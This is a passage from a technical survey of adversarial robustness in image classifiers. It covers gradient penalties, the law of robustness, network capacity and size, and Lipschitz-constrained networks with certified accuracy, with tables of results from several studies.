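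The values of λ are not comparable because Finlay and Oberman squared the norm, which puts less pressure on small gradients, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not. With the finite difference and λ = 1, the pressure on a CIFAR-10 image equals that of the theoretical penalty for 8/255 only if the gradient's ℓ1 norm is about 48, and it is weaker if the norm is smaller. So Finlay and Oberman's strongest setting may have been milder than it looks, and they tested only two values.

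A fixed weight can also be the wrong choice as training goes on. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises an approximation of how strongly the network responds to its input. With standard fixed settings, the penalty improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%, so the paper adjusts the weight λ at every step to keep the penalty and the ordinary loss roughly the same size.

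The effect of pretraining is harder to assess because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started their ImageNet experiments from pretrained networks and did not train a penalised ImageNet network from scratch. Pretraining may well help, since the gradient changes most sharply early in training. But the pretrained ResNet-50 failed with ReLU and succeeded with GELU, so pretraining alone can't explain the improvement over earlier work. There is much stronger evidence that the choice of activation matters.

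The adversarial baselines vary as much as the penalties do. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with FGSM training, and Finlay and Oberman's gap at 8/255 is either 5 or 13 points, depending on the budget of the adversarially trained network. The 2024 ImageNet comparison is the most reliable, because both methods used the same architecture, started from pretrained weights and had a strong training recipe. However, it is a single study of two architectures, and its adversarial baseline used only three attack steps.

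## Does smoothness use up a network's capacity?

Critics who say that a gradient penalty limits a network's capacity may mean that no weights make the network both accurate and smooth, that such weights exist but training doesn't find them, or that the network can no longer fit arbitrary patterns. The last can be an advantage, because a network that can fit arbitrary patterns can also fit the noise in its training data.

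### Three meanings of capacity

Representational capacity is the set of functions that an architecture can compute with some choice of weights. A penalty leaves this set unchanged because it only adds a term to the loss. Even a strict limit on a network's Lipschitz constant (its maximum slope) excludes few classifiers, since dividing the network's scores by that constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same predictions.

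Reachable capacity is the set of functions that training arrives at with a given dataset, optimiser and penalty weight. An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* shows how this can differ from representational capacity. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori trained a small ReLU network on 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x). They first checked that the network could represent a staircase function, flat at every sample and steep in between. It learned one when they added a second point with the same label 0.001 away from each sample. But when they trained on the original samples with a gradient penalty, the network never learned a staircase, and the whole curve became smoother.

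Whether this smoothing helped depended on the penalty weight, λ. With λ = 0.03, the error on fresh points was a tenth of the error without a penalty. With λ = 10, it was about 120 times as large, because the network could no longer fit the curve.

Statistical complexity describes how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and the usual measure is Rademacher complexity. Take the n training inputs and flip a coin for each one to get a label ξᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class whose outputs best match these labels, then average the match over all possible coin flips:

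E[ max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a Rademacher complexity of 1 means the class can reproduce any labelling. A value near 0 means it can hardly match random labels, so a good fit to the training data is a sign of a real pattern. Standard theorems limit the gap between training and test loss to twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows.

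Smoothness lowers this complexity. Suppose two inputs are a distance of 1 apart, and the class contains every function with outputs between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Half the time the coins agree, and a constant function achieves a perfect match of 1. When they disagree, the function has to change sign between the inputs, and the best possible match is L/2 (for L up to 2). The complexity is the average of these two cases, 1/2 + L/4, which is 1 for L = 2, 0.75 for L = 1 and 0.55 for L = 0.2.

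### The law of robustness

The best-known argument that smoothness costs capacity comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They assume that the labels contain noise with variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. A network whose average squared training error is at most σ² − ε must then have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such network has a Lipschitz constant of at least

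(ε/σ) √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. Fitting n labels in any way at all takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof is easiest to follow for labels that are randomly +1 or −1 and a network that fits them exactly. Leaving out constants, it goes as follows:

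1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. The probability that it differs from its average by 1 or more is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. To fit the labels, the function has to be +1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the rest, so it must be far from its average on at least one of these halves. The inputs are independent, so the probability of fitting all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
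3. A network with p weights, each stored to a fixed precision, can compute only about exp(p) different functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², so L has to be at least about √(nd/p).

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, so nd = 47,040,000. The table shows √(nd/p) for several network sizes, assuming inputs have a length of about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1.

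| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

These values show how the bound scales, not how steep a real network must be. Bubeck and Sellke's version for a finite set of functions includes a factor of ε/100, which would reduce the 28 to less than 0.3.

The scaling can't be improved much, because a simple construction nearly achieves it. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly far apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump around each training point, with the label as its height. Storing n points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. With fewer parameters, the function can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This moves the points closer together by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps have to be steeper by the same factor.

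Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, but called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law requires about 47 million parameters if all 784 pixels count as independent dimensions, but images of digits vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, it requires 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The rough agreement on MNIST is weak support for the law because the effective dimension can vary tenfold.

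### How much depends on the assumptions

Step 1 assumes that smooth functions are nearly constant over the data distribution, a property called isoperimetry. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. Real images may not satisfy this assumption.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. They prove one bound that depends on the number of parameters and another that applies to any function. The table compares how the three bounds scale and gives their values for MNIST and 60,000 parameters.

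| Bound | Inputs | Scaling | MNIST value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric | √(nd/p) | 28 |
| Wu and colleagues, p parameters | Any, within a bounded region | √(n/p) | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, any function | Any, within a bounded region | n^(1/d) | 1.01 |

Without isoperimetry, the factor d disappears, and about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. Wu and colleagues consider this closer to practice, since networks with 10 to 100 million parameters, a thousandth of Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, can fit ImageNet robustly. Neither comparison is conclusive, because robust accuracy doesn't measure the Lipschitz constant.

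The bound for any function arises because points in a bounded region get closer together as n grows. Fitting neighbours with different noise requires a steep slope between them, however large the network. This hardly matters in 784 dimensions, but if the images lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, 60,000 of them would give an n^(1/d) of about 3.

Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the weights are not extremely large. Without this assumption, they construct a three-layer network that violates the law by encoding a huge number of functions in a single parameter. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with weights of any size if the activation is piecewise linear, like ReLU. With m hidden units and n training examples, the bound is √(n/m), so a smooth fit needs about one hidden unit per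 training example.

Other work from 2026 extends the law to conditions closer to those of ordinary classifiers. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) covers data with weaker concentration, dependent samples and networks with several outputs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classification, in which a network needs about nd parameters to have both low training error and predictions that are confident relative to its Lipschitz constant.

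Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, start from a network with Lipschitz constant L and average squared training error R. A perturbation of size ρ moves its output by at most Lρ, so its training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². Its test error under attack is at least σ², because nothing can predict the noise. The gap between the two is therefore at least

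σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.1, R = 0.05 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.025. If perturbations don't change the network's output (Lρ = 0), this lower bound rises to 0.05. A network that memorises noise smoothly can therefore look robust on its training set and still do worse on new data.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower limit on the Rademacher complexity of the losses under attack, and from that a bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of functions, the bound is again of order n^(1/d), so allowing for attacks does not change the order. For functions with small losses only, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbation.

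### Slopes at the training images are a different matter

All of these laws concern the Lipschitz constant, while a gradient penalty measures slopes only at the training images. In the bump construction, each bump can have a flat top. The function then fits every noisy label with a gradient of zero at every training image, so a penalty on its output gradients is zero. With fewer parameters, the sides of the bumps must get steeper, but the tops can stay flat, so the Lipschitz constant can grow while the penalty stays at zero.

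Bubeck and Sellke also note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient over the whole distribution is exponentially small, so their law would not hold for average slopes. The law therefore does not prove that a gradient penalty uses up parameters.

The law could still matter indirectly. In the sine experiment, penalising the slope at the samples smoothed the entire curve, and a network that becomes smooth everywhere is subject to the law's limit. An attacker who can move inputs past the flat tops also benefits from the steep sides. But the limit applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that training could avoid it by stopping as soon as the error reaches that level.

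### Image size, late training and new images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how slope and accuracy develop in real networks. Their theory starts with a single untrained neuron connected to d pixels. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of 1/√d, so that the output's size doesn't depend on the number of pixels. The ℓ1 norm of the neuron's gradient is then about d × 1/√d = √d, and an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can shift its output by about ε√d.

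"First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" proves that vulnerability grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of input values, for ReLU networks with almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers. √d is 55 for a colour image with 32 pixels per side and 443 for one with 256. A network that takes the larger image therefore starts out about eight times as vulnerable, to first order.

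Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether training removes this effect. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The copies added no information, and accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew with √d. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth, and accuracy barely fell until the growth had nearly disappeared.

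Part of an ordinary network's slope therefore seems to be left over from initialisation, and training can remove it with almost no loss of accuracy. The rest contributes to accuracy. This would explain why mild penalties often lower accuracy on clean images only slightly, while strong ones lower it by several points.

The balance also changes during training. On the largest images, the test error kept falling until the end, but the cross-entropy loss on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs, and the gradients rose with it. The last few points of accuracy came with much larger gradients, and stopping early made the networks less vulnerable.

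Growing scores could explain some of the rise in the loss and its gradient, but not the rise in the share of predictions that an attack could change.

Even in networks without any defence, gradients on the training images shrank after about 50 epochs and stopped depending on image size, but gradients on the test images grew and still depended on √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, gradients return towards the large values they had at initialisation. The networks' confidence probably adds to the difference, as it does to the similar gap that Srinivas and colleagues measured.

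This gap between training and test images limits what we can conclude from the sine experiment. Its 100 samples covered an interval of length 2, so the curve had little room for error between them. Images with thousands of pixels leave far more room for error between samples.

### When less capacity helps

Drucker and Le Cun introduced their penalty to improve accuracy on new data, and it still does so when training data are scarce. The table shows the test accuracies Varga and colleagues measured with double backpropagation and with a Frobenius penalty on the class scores, which they estimated by random projection.

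| Training data | No penalty | Double backpropagation | Frobenius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 97.29% | 97.98% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 55.63% | 57.45% | 59.24% |
| CIFAR-10, full set | 93.71% | 94.14% | 93.74% |

The MNIST networks also used dropout, and double backpropagation removed a quarter of their remaining errors. The results for small training sets are averages over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, individual runs varied by about two points, so the ranking of the two penalties there is uncertain. The results for the full set come from single runs, and the table shows the best of seven penalty weights, so those gains may be due to chance. On MNIST, the benefit shrank as the training set grew but was still visible with 20,000 images.

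As with the sine curve, too strong a penalty did harm. In one series of MNIST networks, accuracy rose with λ up to about 20 and then collapsed. This threshold was the same for every amount of weight decay. Below it, networks trained with weight decay had larger weights when the gradient penalty was stronger, so the penalty wasn't simply shrinking the weights.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, offer a statistical explanation. They first show that the ordinary loss plus a Jacobian penalty is, to first order, an upper bound on the loss under attack. They then bound how much this penalised loss can grow from training data to new data, using Rademacher complexity. For ℓ2 attacks, their limit on the complexity of the ordinary loss is proportional, apart from a slowly varying factor, to

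√r · √(P/n)

where r is the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian on the training images and P is the number of parameters. A penalty that makes r smaller therefore tightens the guarantee.

However, the guarantee is far too loose to predict a real network's performance. For the network and data in Wu and Li's experiments, the limit it gives is in the thousands, while a ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. The limit also rises with the number of parameters, so it cannot explain why large networks often do well on new data.

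The experiments are more informative. Wu and Li trained a five-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images and attacked it with 20-step PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| λ | Jacobian norm | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 100% | 89.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 100% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 99.4% | 93.6% | 87.6% |

Gu and Rigazio's tests lack evidence like these training accuracies. With λ = 0.01, the Jacobian norm fell more than 100-fold and the network still fitted every training image. With λ = 0.1, the network began to miss a few training images, but test accuracy kept improving. The penalty therefore only slightly reduced the network's ability to fit its training data, and the network lost little that was useful for new images.

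The network had plenty of weights, though, at about 100 per training image. Gu and Rigazio's layer-wise penalty, which favours networks that respond to fewer directions, might also have affected the training fit more.

### Are larger networks more robust?

If robustness takes capacity, larger networks should be easier to make robust, and with adversarial training they are. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not gain any robustness without losing accuracy on clean images, and that the training loss under attack fell as the networks grew.

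Evidence on whether larger networks are more robust without a defence was long contradictory, partly because attacks failed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that larger networks had smaller gradients and resisted gradient-based attacks better, but were no more robust under the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 networks whose widths differed by a factor of 16. The wider network was 10.14 points more accurate under PGD. Correcting for losses that had reached zero and for points without a derivative reduced this lead to 0.41 points, so almost all of it was due to gradient masking.

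Gupta, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with better safeguards in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024). They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, and attacked them on 1,000 test images. Larger networks were more robust to both PGD and AutoAttack, and automatic checks showed no sign that PGD had failed.

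Gupta and colleagues also sampled slopes around the test images. The maximum sampled slope was lower in the more robust networks, except among the convolutional ones. Their results are good evidence that greater size can improve robustness even without a defence. They also agree with the direction that the law of robustness predicts, although sampled slopes are a poor guide to the true Lipschitz constant.

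Greater size also seems to help networks trained with a penalty. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (2022) applied a Jacobian-based penalty to ResNet-20 networks at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the standard width, and to networks of different depths. The larger networks were more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks.

A direct test would vary both network size and penalty weight. If a penalty uses up capacity, wider networks should still fit their training data at penalty weights that stop narrower ones from doing so. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published for gradient penalties.

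The closest evidence comes from *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), which used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. The penalty weight that gave the best robust accuracy was 9 for the narrowest networks, 12 for networks 5 times as wide and 18 for networks 10 times as wide.

Spare capacity in the wider networks could explain this. But at any fixed penalty weight, an attack changed more of the wider networks' predictions, so they may have needed a larger penalty weight to become as stable as the narrower ones. Training accuracy at each combination of width and penalty weight would help tell these explanations apart.

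## Do networks built to be smooth do better than networks penalised into it?

The alternative to a penalty is to constrain every layer so that the whole network has a known bound on its Lipschitz constant. This bound makes it possible to prove, for many images, that no small perturbation will change the network's prediction, which a gradient penalty alone cannot do. Against actual attacks, however, these networks have been less robust than adversarially trained networks with similar clean accuracy.

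### Bounding each layer

If one function stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. A network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' constants. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, work out these constants for common layers. For Euclidean distances, a linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. ReLU and max pooling have a constant of at most 1. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus the product of those layers' constants.

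The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the two can be equal only if each layer stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous layer stretched most. For example, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) both have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. But applying one after the other returns every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Over many layers, these overestimates multiply, which helps explain the bounds of 10¹² and more for Finlay and colleagues' networks.

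Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value, which brings the layer's Lipschitz constant to about 1. Gouk and colleagues let the user choose the limit on this constant. *MaxGain* (2018) describes their method as training with projected gradient steps, which bring the weights back whenever a layer's norm exceeds the limit. This is a hard constraint, whereas an earlier method penalised the sum of the spectral norms. In the final version of their study, Gouk and colleagues (2020) report that accuracy gains were most noticeable with little training data, which is also where gradient penalties helped most.

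Both methods limit only the largest singular value, and the others can be much smaller. If each layer halves a signal, ten layers shrink it to about a thousandth of its original size. Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, which makes the product bound exact for the linear layers.

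*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to keep a matrix orthogonal during training. One starts from an unrestricted square matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the layer's weights. In two dimensions, this gives a rotation, and training θ changes only the angle. ReLU would still shrink the signal by setting negative values to zero, so many of these networks use GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups. For instance, it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), which has the same length.

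### How the network certifies an image

Suppose a network's scores z have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. A perturbation δ can then move z by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. The margin shrinks fastest when the top score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount. In that case it shrinks by √2 times the distance that z moves. The prediction for class y therefore cannot change within the radius

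r = (z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (√2 L)

If the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3 and L = 1, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.57. If the best available bound were L = 4, as it is for the two matrices above, the certified radius for the same scores would be only 0.14.

Computing the certificate takes one run of the network. The certificate guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the attack budget. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, since a certificate can fail to recognise a robust prediction, and at most the accuracy under attack, since an attack can miss adversarial examples.

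A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless its Lipschitz constant L is bounded. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

A gradient penalty doesn't supply this bound, because it acts only at the training images. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with one output is its largest gradient norm anywhere in a convex domain. The largest gradient norm in a sample can be smaller, so using it in the formula would tend to make the radius too large.

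Constrained networks can have the same error if the software underestimates their layer norms. The power method approaches a spectral norm from below. In the earlier example Jacobian, its first estimate was 1.41 when the true value was 2.29, which would inflate a certified radius by about 60%. Brau and colleagues also describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a network robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that percentage allows.

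### Can a 1-Lipschitz network draw any boundary?

Early constrained networks were much less accurate than ordinary ones. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists five designs from 2021 and 2022 whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 71.6% to 78.5%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 93%. Critics concluded that the constraint prevents networks from representing complicated functions.

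Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, replied that this is true of regression, where the output values matter, but not of classification. They point out that rescaling the scores leaves the predictions unchanged, and prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce any two-class classifier whose class regions are closed sets. One such function is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving the input changes this value by at most the distance moved, however jagged the boundary is.

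Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This is consistent with the law of robustness, which applies when outputs have to match labels of a fixed size. A classifier only has to rank the correct class first, and the differences between its scores can be tiny.

They attributed much of the low accuracy to the loss function. For labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x), the cross-entropy loss is

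log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x)))

where the temperature τ is usually 1. An ordinary network can drive this loss towards zero by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Suppose nine identical images belong to the positive class, one image belongs to the negative class, and the distance between the two kinds is 0.2. Their scores can then differ by at most 0.2. With τ = 1, the lowest total loss comes from scores of 2.22 for the nine and 2.02 for the other, which puts the lone image in the wrong class. Only when τ is above about 14 does the lowest loss classify all ten correctly.

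Raising τ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant. It improves the fit to the training data, but wider margins then lower the loss by less. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be barely more accurate than guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. With well-chosen loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 0.4 million weights reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

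The argument settles what 1-Lipschitz functions can represent, but not how large a network has to be or whether training will find good weights. The 99.96% accuracy was measured on the training images, so it doesn't show how well the network handles new images or how large its certified radii are. Brau and colleagues add that GroupSort networks' ability to approximate any 1-Lipschitz function was proved using the ℓ∞ norm, and that the proof doesn't carry over directly to ℓ2 certificates. General approximation results also cover only networks with a single output. Béthune and colleagues described efficient training as an open research area.

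### Choosing the Lipschitz constant

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off by training constrained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different Lipschitz constants. The table gives accuracies in percent. AutoAttack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the certificates are for a smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 0.14 |
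|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 0.28 | none |
| PGD adversarial training | 86.99 | 61.88 | none |
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| L = 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| L = 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves all three measures, which supports Béthune and colleagues' point about the scale of the loss. Above L = 4, clean accuracy rises while robustness falls. Even at L = 128, clean accuracy is 4.4 points below the ordinary network's. This gap probably comes from the architecture or the difficulty of training it, since a Lipschitz limit does not rule out any decision boundary that the ordinary network can produce.

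The last row also shows how conservative a certificate can be. The network with L = 128 keeps 32.76% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5, so it should keep at least that much at 0.14, where the certificate guarantees only 0.77%. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that Lipschitz certificates allow for every output change up to a given size, including some that may be impossible to produce by perturbing the input.

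Chiron and colleagues' own method, Lipschitz Scaling Training, chooses L automatically. After each epoch, it finds the number T by which to divide the scores so that the predicted probabilities best fit a held-out set of images, then replaces L with L/T. This tightens the limit when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it when the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

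The resulting network had 86.59% clean accuracy and 43.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network had almost the same clean accuracy but scored 18.6 points higher under the same attack. Using a loss setting that requires larger margins raised the constrained network's accuracy under attack to 53.04% and its certified accuracy to 63.06%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 76.93%. Chiron and colleagues did not test a gradient penalty.

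### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in their comparisons on ImageNet and at most radii on CIFAR-10. It updates orthogonal matrices directly, so they stay orthogonal up to small numerical errors that training regularly corrects. It shifts some features by one position in each direction instead of using convolutions. This mixes information from neighbouring parts of the image without changing the length of the feature vector. The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with two earlier orthogonal designs, Cayley layers from 2021 and BRONet from 2025. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent at three ℓ2 radii.

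| Network | Weights | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The largest network's clean accuracy is close to that of the ordinary ResNet-18, which is strong evidence that the early losses were not an unavoidable result of the constraint. But reaching that accuracy took 512 million weights and many artificial training images. Without the extra images, going from 64 to 256 million weights improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

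None of these radii matches the 0.5 budget in Chiron and colleagues' attacks, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Certified accuracy allows a rough comparison with a penalised network. With randomised smoothing, Finlay and Oberman's penalised network had a certified accuracy of 53% at a radius of 0.25. The 256-million-weight LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 58.8% at 0.28, so it does better at 0.25 too, and its guarantee does not depend on random sampling. But it is also a much newer and probably much larger network.

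On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. BRONet had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy at that radius with 86 million weights and generated training images. The gain was larger at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. However, this LipNeXt's clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

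Extra width still helps at that radius. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no further gain.

These ImageNet certificates can't be compared with the attacks on the penalised Swin transformer, because an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change a 224×224 colour image by a Euclidean distance of up to about 6, far beyond either certified radius. But the Swin transformer's clean accuracy was 77.78%, about 21 points above LipNeXt's best. It also uses attention, which compares parts of the input by multiplying them together. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs are unbounded, and they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. A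 gradient penalty needs only derivatives at the training images, so it works with standard attention.
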